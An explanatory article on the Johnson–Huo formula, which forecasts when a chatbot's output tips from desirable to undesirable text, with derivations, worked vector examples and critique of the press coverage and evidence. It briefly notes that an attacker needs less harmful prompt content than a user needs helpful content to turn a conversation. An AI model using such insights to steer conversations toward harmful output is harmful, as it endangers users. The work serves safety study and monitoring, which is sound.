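# The Johnson–Huo formula for predicting when a chatbot turns to harmful answers

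## What the study claims, and the parts of a chatbot it concerns

The Johnson–Huo formula is a short mathematical expression for predicting how much acceptable text an AI chatbot will produce before it starts producing undesirable text. It applies to language models, the programs inside chatbots such as ChatGPT that write by repeatedly working out a likely next word. Neil F. Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo published the study on 8 October 2026 in *Patterns*, a Cell Press journal. According to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Johnson is a physics professor and Huo a doctoral student at George Washington University.

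*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, a preprint that Johnson and Huo posted in May 2026, presents a formula with three possible results for any given conversation. The model may turn to undesirable output at once, it may turn after a run of acceptable output, whose length the formula estimates, or it may keep to acceptable output for good. Johnson and Huo call the turn "tipping".

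In Talker News' *Simple formula could predict when AI chatbots will go ‘rogue’* (2026), Johnson claims that "Until now, nobody could say when that flip would happen." Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026), in Spanish, has the fullest record of what the two men said that day. In it, Huo traces the fault to the smallest part of the system, a single unit of its "attention", and Johnson compares the method to the way physicists in his field explain a complex material by understanding one representative atom. Huo finds the delayed case chilling because the user has learned to trust the model from several good answers by the time it turns.

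"Until now" needs a small correction, since Johnson and Huo had announced a formula for the same event eighteen months earlier, in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). Their university, George Washington University, promoted that formula in *New Paper Explores Jekyll and Hyde Tipping Point in AI* (2025), which attributed the event to the model's attention being stretched too thin. The 2026 work emphasizes competition between desirable and undesirable content for that attention.

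Two preprints from 2026 lay out the theory at length. The February one, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), focuses on models that run on phones and reports tests on six of them, with 15 correct predictions in 16 clear cases. The May preprint reports 18 correct predictions out of 19, across seven models. Press accounts of the journal article combine the May numbers with the February emphasis on phones, so the article seems to draw on both preprints.

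In the February preprint, Johnson and Huo declare no external or sponsored funding, and Huo declares no competing interests. Johnson is a co-founder of d-AI-ta Consulting LLC, which aims to give practical advice on using AI. The preprint describes the firm as not directly related to the paper, but the firm's business is fairly close to the subject, since the preprint proposes a monitor for AI models in use.

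Much of the press used stronger words than the study's claim supports. Live Science and Talker News both described chatbots that "go rogue", a phrase mostly used for a machine that pursues its own ends against its owners, whereas the study concerns a change in the kind of text a chatbot produces. A news index listed the Live Science article under a headline about an "early warning system", which for now is a formula and a suggestion that future phones could have a warning light. The most dramatic version was Pérez Colomé (2026), *La IA no distingue el bien del mal*, which came from the Spanish newspaper El País by way of Argentina's La Nación and appeared under a headline about two physicists exposing what big companies want to hide. The February preprint exposes no company's secrets; its evidence comes from openly available models and a published report on ChatGPT. Townsend (2026), in *Formula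 Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad*, was more careful and limited the claim to local models, which run on the user's own device.

Компьютерное Обозрение, a Ukrainian trade magazine, overstates the formula's accuracy in *Проста математична формула здатна передбачити момент «збою» AI-чатботів* (2026), reporting that it correctly predicted both the fact and the moment of the shift in 18 of 19 cases. In the May preprint, those 18 successes are predictions of whether the turn comes immediately or later, and a prediction of "later" counts as correct even if the moment is off.

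### What "undesirable" means

An answer the study calls "undesirable" may be accurate and still dangerous, as its authors explained to Europa Press. The May preprint's example is usable advice about weapons for someone whose earlier messages signal violent intent.

Johnson and Huo leave it to whoever applies the formula to define a bad answer, by collecting sample phrases of wanted and unwanted output. For a medical assistant, they suggest clinical guidelines as the wanted examples and documented misdiagnoses as the unwanted ones. For a financial assistant, they suggest documents approved by a compliance department and records of mis-selling. For a legal assistant, they suggest case law and rules of professional conduct, and the records of attorneys who have faced sanctions. The same arithmetic can therefore serve different professions, countries and languages, but each forecast depends on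 somebody's choice of phrases. A hospital might class the maximum dose of a sedative as desirable output while a chat app for teenagers classes it as undesirable, and the two could then get opposite forecasts for the same conversation.

The authors shorten all this to four letters. In their standing example, the shape of the Earth, Johnson and Huo use them as follows:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
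|---|---|---|
| A | neutral content, such as the user's question | "Is it flat?" |
| B | desirable output | "Round" |
| C | any other content | a remark on another subject |
| D | undesirable output | "Flat" |

Small grammatical words such as "the" get no letter, and a conversation becomes a string of letters. For example, ABBD is a question, two desirable outputs and an undesirable one. The tipping point, written n\*, is the number of Bs before the first D, so it is 2 in ABBD and 0 in AD. To check whether the labelling was a matter of taste, the authors gave the same definitions to three commercial chatbots (Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude), and all three produced the same strings as the authors' hand labelling. This agreement is reassuring for an example as clear-cut as round against flat, but less so for medical advice. In the May preprint, the letter C stands for the whole conversation so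 far.

Each letter also names a region inside the model made up of outputs with similar meaning. The authors call this region a basin, like a valley in a landscape. "The Earth is round" and "Our planet is a sphere" would lie in the same basin.

D is a broad category. When the authors checked their February predictions against whole sentences, they counted a sentence as D if it was incorrect, off-topic, harmful or degenerate, meaning broken text of the kind weak models produce. An off-topic sentence from a small model is therefore in the same class as one that encourages self-harm. Much of what the study counts as tipping is much milder than the dangers in the news reports.

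### Why phones

Johnson and Huo estimate in their February preprint that more than half the world's population carries a device that can run a ChatGPT-like model without an internet connection. Some people have good reason to want an offline model. A physician in the United States may break HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health records, by sending patient data to a remote server. An attorney has to keep what clients say confidential. Soldiers may have no connection, and many other people, including teenagers, want to ask questions in private. Johnson told Europa Press, roughly, that the people most attracted to offline AI are also those whom a correct but undesirable answer would harm most.

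A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can filter the answers, watch for problems and repair the model when it finds a fault. It cannot do any of this for a copy running on an offline phone, which keeps whatever weaknesses it had when it was installed.

The argument is sound for safeguards outside the model but weaker for those inside it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes the numbers that make up the model, and those go wherever the model goes, online or off. Johnson and Huo's separate objection to such training is that it gives no forecast of when it will fail. As evidence of demand, they report that 66% of U.S. physicians use AI professionally and that 12.5% of young adults use it for mental health guidance, but these figures cover AI of every kind, and most of it may well run on company servers.

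### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. For example, "Is the Earth flat?" has five tokens, including the question mark.

The model represents each token by a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that the authors use for their sample conversations, the list has 768 entries. Nobody can picture 768 dimensions, so Johnson and Huo illustrate their theory with vectors of just two numbers, which one can draw as arrows on paper:

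A = (0.4, −0.3)  B = (0.8, 0)  D = (0.9, 0.5)

The theory depends on the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying two vectors' first entries, multiplying their second entries, and adding the results. So A·B is 0.4 × 0.8 + (−0.3) × 0 = 0.32, while A·D is 0.4 × 0.9 + (−0.3) × 0.5 = 0.21. The dot product is large when two vectors point the same way, and on that measure the neutral question A is closer to the desirable answer B than to the undesirable answer D. But it also grows with the vectors' length, so B has a larger dot product with D (0.72) than with itself (0.64) because D is longer.

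Attention heads, the units that let a language model take earlier words into account, work with dot products. In "The Earth is old, and it is round", a head working on "it" might give most of its weight to "Earth". In the two-symbol conversation AB, the head takes the dot product of the latest symbol, B, with each symbol so far, including B itself. The resulting scores are B·A = 0.32 and B·B = 0.64.

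A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Here e^0.32 is about 1.38 and e^0.64 about 1.90, so A gets a share of 0.42 and B a share of 0.58.

The head adds up the vectors, using those shares as weights. The sum is the context vector, 0.42 × A + 0.58 × B, or about (0.63, −0.13). It blends the conversation so far, giving the most weight to the most relevant parts. The authors call it the model's compass needle because its direction governs what comes next. A real head also multiplies every vector by tables of numbers that the model learned in training, and it scales the scores down before applying softmax.

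A model contains many attention heads, arranged in layers. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, and Pythia-12B, the largest of the seven models in the May tests, has 36. The model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token's position, and every layer adds its results to it. If the running vector is (0.4, −0.3) and a layer adds (0.1, 0.2), the next layer receives (0.5, −0.1). Each layer's results come from its attention heads and from a small network, the MLP, that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probability of each possible next token.

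The model then selects one token, and this step can be random. Suppose the conversation is only A, so the context vector is also A, and the choice is between B, with a score of 0.32, and D, with 0.21. Greedy decoding always selects the most probable option, here B, and gives the same output on every run. The program can instead draw at random according to the probabilities, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is. It divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 1, B has a 53% chance and D 47%. At 0.1, the chance of B rises to 75%, and at 0.01 B is almost certain.

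Johnson and Huo mostly use greedy decoding or very low temperatures to rule out unlucky draws as the explanation for tipping. The models tip even when chance plays no part. Johnson and Huo add that the same tendency persists at higher temperatures in a noisier form.

GPT-2 is a base model, meaning that OpenAI trained it only to continue text. Given "Is the Earth flat?", it might continue with an answer or with more questions, as a document containing that question might. The models behind commercial chatbots get further training, in which their makers reward helpful replies and refusals of harmful requests. Johnson and Huo treat GPT-2's lack of such training as a strength of their evidence. They argue that because GPT-2 turns to harmful answers without this training and commercial chatbots still do so after it, the cause must lie in the underlying machinery that both share.

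That inference is reasonable, but it leaves open how often a chat-trained model would tip. GPT-2 had no safeguard that could fail when it continued a question about a flat Earth with flat-Earth talk. The February preprint presents GPT-2 as representative of phone models because they are similar in size and basic design, but those similarities don't show what further training does. Johnson and Huo allow that such training can, in principle, move B and D so far apart that the model stays with B permanently. They add that a new subject or a hostile prompt could bring back the conditions for tipping.

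## The competition inside one attention head, and the formula it yields

The formula first appeared in April 2025 with a different explanation. At the time, Johnson and Huo attributed the turn to "the AI's attention spreading so thin it suddenly snaps". Attention spreads thinner because softmax divides it into shares that always add up to 1. Each new word of output takes a share, so the shares of the earlier words shrink.

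Johnson and Huo worked with a single simplified attention head, which has a fixed vector for every word and none of the learned tables. Earlier that month, in *Capturing AI's Attention* (2025), the two physicists had treated such a head as a system of interacting particles and used it to discuss repetition, bias and invented facts. Their second April paper added a way to calculate when the output turns. In its example, the formula and a full simulation of the head both put the turn at step 10. Johnson and Huo acknowledge that the two had to agree, because the formula is exact algebra for this head. The simulation therefore only checks the algebra for mistakes, and other evidence is needed to show whether a working chatbot behaves like the head.

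In *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (August 2025), Johnson and Huo rewrote the calculation in the language of magnetism. A spin is a tiny magnet, drawn as an arrow, and in many materials two neighbouring spins have less energy when their arrows line up. Johnson and Huo treat each token as a spin. The energy between two tokens is their dot product with the sign reversed, softmax is an average over a system at a temperature of 1, and the context vector is the system's overall magnetization. The head outputs the token with the lowest energy. Tipping occurs when two energy levels cross. D's energy starts above B's, falls faster as the Bs accumulate, and ends below it.

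The translation gives physicists familiar tools, but it yields the same formula and predictions as in April. It also led to two proposed repairs. "Gap cooling" widens the gap between the two leading candidates when they come too close, and "temperature annealing" adjusts the temperature to balance the risk of tipping against the risk of too much randomness. Johnson and Huo report that both improved performance on a simple GPT-2 benchmark.

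In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention* (2025), Bhattacharjee and Lee, two materials researchers outside the group, tested the spin picture on GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads. They used the model's learned numbers and 20 factual prompts they had written. For every head and prompt, they calculated how far the head should push a correct next word ahead of a wrong one, and compared this with the whole model's preference. The strongest correlation for any head was about −0.70, which they present as the first strong evidence for the spin picture in a working model. The correlation is negative because this head pushed hardest against the correct word when the model as a whole favoured it.

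The result is weaker than it sounds because Bhattacharjee and Lee picked the best of 144 heads. For any one head, a correlation that strong over 20 prompts would turn up by chance less than once in a thousand tries, but picking the best of 144 raises the odds to roughly one in ten. They also switched heads off on a prompt about what cows eat, which GPT-2 gets wrong. Switching off the supposedly obstructive head should have raised the model's preference for the correct word, but the preference fell slightly, from −0.85 to −0.88. It fell further, to −1.72, when they switched off a head that had predicted little. They looked only at the next word, so none of this tests tipping, but it is a reason not to infer a model's behaviour from a single head.

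By February 2026 the explanation of tipping had changed, though not everywhere. On 11 February George Washington University's *The Hidden Tipping Point Inside AI Medical Advice* (2026) still described the AI's attention as overstretched. Six days later Johnson and Huo released a preprint with "competition for attention" in its title. In that account B and D are two basins that compete for the head's context vector, and the head tips once the accumulated Bs have raised D's score above B's. The April paper had already mentioned a competition for attention when it explained the terms of the formula, but the preprint put the competition first.

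Johnson and Huo published this line of work in *PNAS Nexus* before the October 2026 announcement. Their paper, *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (2026), combines the two vocabularies. Output basins compete inside a single "effective" head, and the mapping to spins yields the formula. They acknowledge how simple this picture is, comparing it to a paper plane, which cannot capture all the details of modern aviation. They report that the formula predicted the right regime in 94% of the unambiguous cases across six models. That matches the February preprint's 15 out of 16, so the two papers probably describe the same test, and counting them as separate successes would be a mistake.

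### Deriving the formula

The derivation needs only dot products and softmax. This example reuses the February preprint's vectors, A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5), and assumes that the head always selects the higher-scoring of B and D.

For the prompt A, the head outputs B, because A's dot product is 0.32 with B and only 0.21 with D. The conversation is now AB, and its context vector is about (0.63, −0.13). This vector's dot product is 0.50538 with B and 0.50546 with D. The head therefore outputs D, by a margin of less than 0.0001, and the conversation becomes ABD.

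The head stopped producing B even though the context vector was moving towards B. Both scores rose, but D's rose faster. If the head had kept producing B indefinitely, the context vector would have become almost equal to B, with scores of nearly 0.64 for B and nearly 0.72 for D, so D was bound to take the lead at some point.

To find that point in general, suppose the head has produced n Bs after the prompt A. The latest symbol is B, so the head weighs every symbol by its dot product with B. The prompt gets a weight of e^(A·B), and each of the n Bs gets e^(B·B). The context vector c is therefore

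c = [e^(A·B) A + n e^(B·B) B] / Z

where Z is the sum of all the weights, which turns them into shares. The tipping point lies where c has equal dot products with B and D. Z divides both sides of that equation, so it drops out, and what remains is a balance:

e^(A·B) × (A·B − A·D) = n × e^(B·B) × (B·D − B·B)

The left side is the prompt's pull towards B. The right side is the total pull towards D from the Bs so far, and each B adds the same amount. Dividing the left side by the pull of a single B gives n.

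A real prompt has many symbols, and each adds its own pull to the left side. With that sum, and one adjustment to the exponentials, the formula in the February preprint is

n\* = [Σ (P·B − P·D) × e^(P·B / T_eff)] / [(B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B / T_eff)]

Here P stands for each symbol of the prompt or earlier conversation, and Σ means adding up the results for all of them. The first bracket on top, P·B − P·D, measures how much better a symbol matches desirable output (B) than undesirable output (D), and it is negative if the symbol matches D better. The exponential next to it measures how much attention the head gives the symbol once it has begun producing Bs. Symbols that have less in common with B get less attention but still count. On the bottom, B·D − B·B is the amount by which each new B helps D more than it helps B, and the exponential is the attention that each B receives. The answer is rarely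 a whole number, so Johnson and Huo round it up. If it is 2.3, for example, the head tips after three Bs.

T_eff is a divisor inside the attention head. Before softmax, a working head divides its scores by the square root of the number of entries in the vectors it compares. In GPT-2 those vectors have 64 entries, so the divisor is 8. Bhattacharjee and Lee treat this divisor as a temperature because it evens out the shares, as heat evens out the states of a physical system. T_eff is separate from the temperature setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is.

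The value of T_eff can change the forecast. At T_eff = 1, the example gives 0.998, which rounds up to 1. At T_eff = 8, the exponentials are closer together and the same vectors give 1.32, which rounds up to 2. In the cases they studied in real models, Johnson and Huo found that the exponentials changed n\* by less than 1%, so n\* depended almost entirely on the ratio of the dot-product differences.

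The April version ended with an extra term, "− g", where g is the number of good words already in the prompt. Later versions dropped it because the sum already counts those words. Each B in the prompt adds the negative of the denominator to the numerator, which lowers n\* by 1. For the prompt AB, the formula gives 0.998 − 1 = −0.002, which rounds up to 0, so the next output should be D, which matches the step-by-step calculation.

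Johnson and Huo's May preprint uses a shorter version, with a single vector C for the whole conversation so far:

n\* = [C·(D − B)] / [B·(B − D)] × e^(B·(C − B))

The numerator and denominator have both changed sign, so the result is the same, and T_eff has disappeared. For the prompt A, the short version again gives 0.998. But C is an average over the conversation, so it doesn't reflect the conversation's length. The average of A and A is A, so the short version forecasts one B for the prompt AA, while the full version forecasts two. Adding the two vectors instead gives 2.75 and a forecast of three, which also differs from the full version. The May preprint allows for this by restoring the sum when the conversation is a string of symbols, but anyone who uses the short version on a long conversation should expect some error in the count.

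The balance between the two pulls also helps decide which of the authors' explanations is better. In the example, A favours B by 0.11 and each B favours D by 0.08. The two pulls cancel when A's share of the attention is 0.08 / (0.11 + 0.08), or 42.11%. A has all the attention at the start and 42.07% after one B, which is just too little for the head to keep favouring B. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) derives the one-head formula this way, treating the prompt's share of the attention as a kind of memory that fades to a critical level.

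The head's attention to the prompt does shrink, and this sets the timing of the tip, but it shrinks in every conversation. With D at (0.7, 0.5), A's share falls exactly as before, to 42% after one B and 7% after ten, yet the head never tips. B's dot product with this D is 0.56, which is below B's dot product with itself, 0.64, so more Bs only strengthen B. Reduced attention to the prompt does no harm when no rival to B gains from it, which is a good reason to prefer the 2026 explanation.

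### Checking the inequalities before using the formula

The derivation assumes that the head begins with B and that further Bs pull it towards D. If either assumption fails, the formula still produces a number, but it can be badly wrong.

The May preprint therefore distinguishes three regimes. If the conversation so far has a larger dot product with D than with B, the head tips at once and n\* is 0. If the dot product with B is larger, the outcome depends on how B·D compares with B·B. If B·D is larger than B·B, the head produces some Bs before it tips, and the formula estimates how many. If B·D is smaller, B is stable, so the head keeps producing it and n\* is infinite.

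Four positions of D, with A and B as before and T_eff at 1, show what happens when someone skips the check:

| D | A·D (A·B is 0.32) | B·D (B·B is 0.64) | Result of the formula | What the head produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.5) | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.998 | one B, then D |
| (0.9, 0) | 0.36 | 0.72 | −0.36 | D at once |
| (0.7, 0.5) | 0.13 | 0.56 | −1.72 | B for good |
| (0.6, −0.5) | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.32 | D at once |

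The formula is right for D at (0.9, 0.5), and also for D at (0.9, 0), where a small negative number rounds up to 0. With D at (0.6, −0.5), it predicts tipping too late. The top of the fraction is negative because A favours D, and the bottom is negative because B favours itself, so the minus signs cancel. The result, 0.32, rounds up to one good output, but the head produces none. With D at (0.7, 0.5), the formula gives −1.72. The February preprint doesn't allow n\* to fall below zero, so someone who applied the formula blindly would change this to 0 and predict immediate tipping, although this is the only one of the four conversations that never tips.

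Johnson and Huo seem to have run into this problem in February. For the question "Are vaccines dangerous?" they report that GPT-2's A·D is larger than its A·B. By their own step-by-step reasoning, D should come at once, yet they forecast four Bs before the turn. They also describe evaluating the formula with vectors of equal length, and call the formula "mathematically well-posed" in that case because B·B is always larger than B·D. But under that condition the head either tips at once or never tips, so there is no delay to count. In the May preprint, Johnson and Huo use a safer procedure. They compare the two dot products first, report 0 if D's is at least as large, and use the formula only if B's is larger.

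Delayed tipping requires B·D to exceed B·B, which can happen only if D is longer than B and points in roughly the same direction. In the example, B has a length of 0.8 and D about 1.03, with an angle of 29 degrees between them. Shrinking D to B's length without turning it lowers B·D from 0.72 to about 0.56, which is below B·B (0.64), so B becomes stable. A forecast of delayed tipping therefore depends partly on the lengths of a model's vectors, and is sensitive to the normalization steps that rescale them in a real model.

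For the output to stay undesirable after the turn, Johnson and Huo add the condition that D·D is larger than B·D. This always holds in the delayed regime, because D is the longer vector. After ABD, the context vector's dot product is 0.78 with D and 0.61 with B, so the next output is D again. Each further D widens the gap, so this simple head keeps producing D after a delayed turn.

The algebra does not depend on which output is labeled "desirable" and which "undesirable". Swapping the labels gives a formula for how many Ds a model produces before it turns to B, and the May preprint includes two GPT-2 conversations that go from bad to good in this way. Johnson and Huo suggest in their August 2025 paper that B and D could equally be two camps of political thought. However, a given pair of basins allows a delayed turn only from the shorter vector to the longer.

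### The preprint's example, with added content

The February preprint uses its three vectors to show how the rest of the prompt changes the forecast. It adds a symbol C, for content on another subject, and places two Cs between two As to make the prompt ACCA.

Each symbol in the prompt contributes a fixed amount to n\*. With T_eff at 1, the denominator is 0.08 × e^0.64, or 0.1517. Each A adds 0.11 × e^0.32, or 0.1515, to the numerator, so it raises n\* by 0.998 of a B.

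Suppose C is (0.2, 0.2), which leans towards D. Its dot product is 0.16 with B and 0.28 with D, so each C adds −0.12 × e^0.16 to the numerator and lowers n\* by 0.928. If C is (−0.2, −0.2), the dot products become −0.16 and −0.28, so each C adds 0.12 × e^−0.16 and raises n\* by 0.674.

| Prompt | C | Sum | n\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.998 | 1 |
| AA | none | 1.997 | 2 |
| ACCA | (0.2, 0.2) | 1.997 − 1.856 = 0.141 | 1 |
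| ACCA | (−0.2, −0.2) | 1.997 + 1.348 = 3.345 | 4 |

Compared with the prompt AA, content that leans towards D moves the turn forward from two Bs to one, and content that leans away from D delays it to four. The two Cs are exact opposites, but their effects differ in size because the head attends more strongly to the C that aligns with B. At least with these vectors, a user would need more helpful content to protect a conversation than an attacker would need harmful content to turn it.

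Longer prompts also need a separate check that the first output is B. Before the head has produced any B, the latest symbol is the last one in the prompt, so the head weights each symbol by its dot product with that last symbol. For ACCA with C at (0.2, 0.2), the context vector's initial score is 0.249 for B and 0.241 for D, so the head begins with B and the forecast of 1 holds.

The formula compares only B and D, but A is also a possible output. With C at (−0.2, −0.2), the context vector's dot product with A starts at 0.133, higher than the 0.112 for B and much higher than the value for D. A head free to choose any of the four symbols would therefore first produce two more As. Each extra A raises n\* by another 0.998, so the head would then produce six Bs before the first D, instead of four.

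Johnson and Huo described such a case in their August 2025 paper. Using a slightly different set of vectors, with C at (−0.15, −0.2), they found two tipping points in a row, from A to B and then from B to D. They argue that each crossing involves only the two leading symbols, so the formula can describe each in turn, with that pair in the roles of B and D. This works, but the forecaster has to know which symbols will lead, and in what order. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so there are many candidates, and Johnson and Huo expect the set of tipping points to grow more complex as the vocabulary grows.

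Added content has no effect if its vector is at right angles to both B and D, because its dot product with each is zero and it contributes nothing to the sum. In their April paper, Johnson and Huo used this to answer a question that had been in the news, whether it is worth being polite to a chatbot. They argued that words like "please" and "thank you" have little to do with the subject of the conversation, so their vectors should be nearly at right angles to B and D, and politeness should make no difference to tipping. In the August paper's example of such a C, the prompt A gives 2.65, or three Bs, and ACCA gives 5.29, or six Bs, all from the two As. But the same paper also mentions politeness as an example of the C that caused two tipping points, and that C was not at right angles to the other vectors. Where "please" lies in a real model has to be measured, and the April paper contains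 only calculations with chosen vectors.

A larger A·B could delay tipping, because it raises both the bracket and the exponential in the numerator. Doubling A to (0.8, −0.6) lifts n\* from 0.998 to 2.75, and the head produces three Bs instead of one. Johnson and Huo propose that a model's builder could aim for this in training, or that a user could choose prompts with the same effect. A delay is enough if n\* is larger than the number of outputs in the longest answer the model can give, because the user then never sees a D.

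The bottom of the fraction is more sensitive to error because it is a small difference between two larger numbers, 0.72 − 0.64 in the example. If D's first entry is 0.89 instead of 0.9, the result becomes 1.15 and the forecast goes from one B to two. At 0.81 the forecast is 14, and at 0.8 the head never tips. Anyone who estimates B and D from a handful of sample phrases will make errors larger than these, so the exact count is much less reliable than the prediction of whether the turn is immediate or delayed.

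Even without such errors, the count can be off by one. In an example in their July 2026 paper, Huo and Johnson get 3.080 from the one-head formula and describe this as very close to the three Bs they observed before the first D. But rounding up, as the February preprint's rule requires, would give four.

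## From one attention head to a whole model

A working chatbot contains far more than the head in the derivation. The formula omits these parts:

| Part of a working model | What it does | In the one-head formula |
|---|---|---|
| Many heads per layer | Each computes its own attention shares, and the layer adds up the results | One head |
| Many layers | Each works on the vectors that the previous layer produced | One layer |
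| Query and key matrices | Learned tables that transform two tokens' vectors before the head takes their dot product | Absent; the head compares the vectors directly |
| Value matrix | A learned table that transforms each vector before the head adds it to the context vector | Absent |
| Layer normalization | Rescales a vector to a standard length before a head or an MLP reads it | Absent |
| MLP | A small network that reshapes the vector at each position separately | Absent |
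| Position information | Separates "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" | Absent; reordering the prompt leaves the sum unchanged |

In their April 2025 paper, Johnson and Huo left deep models with many heads to future work. They noted that other researchers had varied the number of heads without much effect on performance, but a model's tipping point could move even if its overall performance stayed the same. By August they were arguing more generally that a theory of the turn need not cover every detail of a model's layers, because ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini differ in design and yet all sometimes turn from good output to bad. That is a good reason to look for a shared cause, but the cause need not be the attention head, because these models also share MLPs, normalization and training on human text that contains many bad answers.

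### Adding the layers back

The February preprint starts from an equation for the residual stream, the running vector at each position:

r_n^(t) = r_n^(t−1) + Σ_h Attn^(t,h)(LN(r_1^(t−1)), …, LN(r_n^(t−1))) + MLP^(t)(LN(r_n^(t−1)))

Here n is the position, t the layer and h the head, and LN stands for layer normalization. The new vector at a position is the old one, plus each head's output, computed from all positions so far, plus the MLP's output, computed from that position alone. Johnson and Huo call the equation exact. It fits Pythia, where the MLP takes the same input as the heads, but it needs a small change for GPT-2, where the MLP takes the vector after the heads' outputs have been added.

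Nobody can solve this equation by hand for a trained model, so Huo and Johnson solve a reduced version in their July 2026 paper. They call it a "many-body" theory, the physicists' term for a system in which many parts act on one another. They delete the normalization and the MLPs, keep one head per layer, ignore position, and replace every learned matrix with the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged. At each layer, a vector can then either skip the layer or pass through attention. Twelve layers give 2^12, or 4,096, routes through the model, and the final vector is the sum over all of them. Huo and Johnson compare this to Richard Feynman's method in quantum physics of summing over every possible path.

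For a prompt A followed by some Bs, the final vector is still a mixture of A and B. Let L be the weight of A in that mixture at the latest position. Each layer doubles the total weight, so after t layers A's share is L / 2^t, and the model tips when that share falls to a critical value:

L / 2^t = [B·(D − B)] / [(A − B)·(B − D)]

The February preprint has the same condition, using P for the input and a single symbol L on the left. With the vectors used earlier, A = (0.4, −0.3), B = (0.8, 0) and D = (0.9, 0.5), the right side is 0.421, the same critical share as for one head. Adding layers doesn't change this value, only how much of A remains.

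The skip route alone greatly lowers the estimate of n\*. In the original head, A's share after one B is 0.4207, barely below the critical value. A layer with a skip route also keeps a full copy of B at that position, which halves A's share to 0.210. The estimate before rounding drops from 0.998 to 0.14, and the forecast stays at one B only because the estimate is rounded up. Huo and Johnson derive the one-head formula as the case of one layer without a skip route, but every layer of GPT-2 and Pythia has a skip route.

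Further layers work in the opposite direction. Each gives the latest position another chance to draw on the prompt, so A's share rises with depth and tipping comes later. How much later depends on what happens to the vectors' lengths. The table follows A's share after one B, first with the vectors left to grow and then with every vector halved after each layer, a simple form of normalization that Huo and Johnson also consider:

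| Layers | A's share, vectors left to grow | A's share, vectors halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.329 | 0.387 |
| 3 | 0.353 | 0.530 |
| 4 | 0.353 | 0.642 |

If the vectors are left to grow, their dot products soon become so large that softmax gives nearly all the attention to a single token, here the latest B. A's share stays at 0.353, below the critical 0.421, so the model tips after one B however many layers it has. Huo and Johnson also find that adding layers stops making a difference in their own examples, where about five layers are enough to fix the tipping point in stacks of up to 20. This is the best argument for replacing a deep model with a shallow one.

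With halving, the vectors stay short and attention stays spread out, so A's share keeps rising. From three layers on, it exceeds 0.421, and the model produces a second B instead of tipping. Huo and Johnson acknowledge that in this limit the delay grows without bound as layers are added. According to the February preprint, normalization, MLPs and extra layers can shift n\* without removing the mechanism. The shift is small in its small examples, where n\* is 3 for attention alone and 4 with layer normalization, and the model with an MLP still tips, but at a different time. But if the delay keeps growing as layers are added, the turn may come after the end of any answer a user will read.

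Huo and Johnson therefore measured how trained models behave. They ran GPT-2 on 360 prompts of six grammatical types and calculated the "disorder" of each layer's attention, which is 0 when one token gets all the attention and 1 when every token gets an equal share. In full GPT-2, disorder fell towards the frozen limit in the deeper layers, except the last one. It also fell when they removed both the MLPs and normalization, but when they removed only the MLPs, attention stayed close to evenly spread.

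GPT-2 does seem to freeze, which supports using a shallow substitute, but it freezes for a different reason. GPT-2 normalizes the input to each head, so growing vectors can't sharpen its attention as they do in the reduced model. Huo and Johnson attribute the freezing to the learned matrices and the MLPs, which the derivation leaves out.

They also made each layer in turn attend only to the current token and measured the length of the repeating cycle in the output. Changing frozen layers had the least effect, while changing a high-disorder layer often reduced the output to one endlessly repeated token. This test shows which layers keep a model from getting stuck in repetition, but not which ones move it from good advice to bad.

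### The dressed atom

Johnson and Huo borrow an idea from physics to get from the multilayer condition to the short formula. In a material, neighbouring atoms affect each other. Physicists often describe a "dressed" atom, whose properties already include its neighbours' average effect, so that they can apply the equations for a single atom instead of following every neighbour. Johnson and Huo likewise replace the whole stack of layers with one effective head, the one in their *PNAS Nexus* paper.

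In practice, the dressing comes from where Johnson and Huo measure the vectors. They run the prompt and the sample phrases through the model and take the vectors for A, B and D from the penultimate layer, after nearly all the heads and MLPs have acted. In the February preprint, they report that the formula predicts correctly only with vectors from that layer and fails with vectors from early layers.

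This makes the approximation more plausible, since the measured vectors contain whatever the model has learned about the subject. It also makes a forecast of immediate tipping less impressive. By the penultimate layer, the model has almost finished choosing its next word, so comparing C·D with C·B comes close to reading the answer one layer early. Forecasting delayed tipping is more ambitious because it requires predicting how the late-layer vector will move as sentences accumulate. That prediction uses the effective head, which assumes that each new B enters an average weighted by plain dot products. One could test this assumption directly by tracking the vector through a long answer from a real model and comparing its path with that average.

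### When the vectors have equal length

The analogy is weakest for length, because delayed turns depend on D being longer than B, and layer normalization removes most differences in length.

Rescaled to length 1, the three vectors become A = (0.8, −0.6), B = (1, 0) and D = (0.874, 0.486). The prompt's dot product with B is still larger than with D, at 0.80 against 0.41. But B·B is now 1 and B·D only 0.87, so every further B strengthens B and the head never tips. No other choice of directions would make it tip, because the dot product of two vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is below 1 unless they point the same way.

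Johnson and Huo discuss this case in the February preprint as the "cosine-normalized limit", because layer normalization, they say, places the penultimate vectors on a "fuzzy sphere". For their tests they prefer raw dot products, which keep the vectors' lengths, because they say these mirror the score inside an attention head and so give the right direction of tipping. They add that the two methods agree on that direction unless the prompt lies very close to the boundary, and that the raw margin is 10 to 100 times larger.

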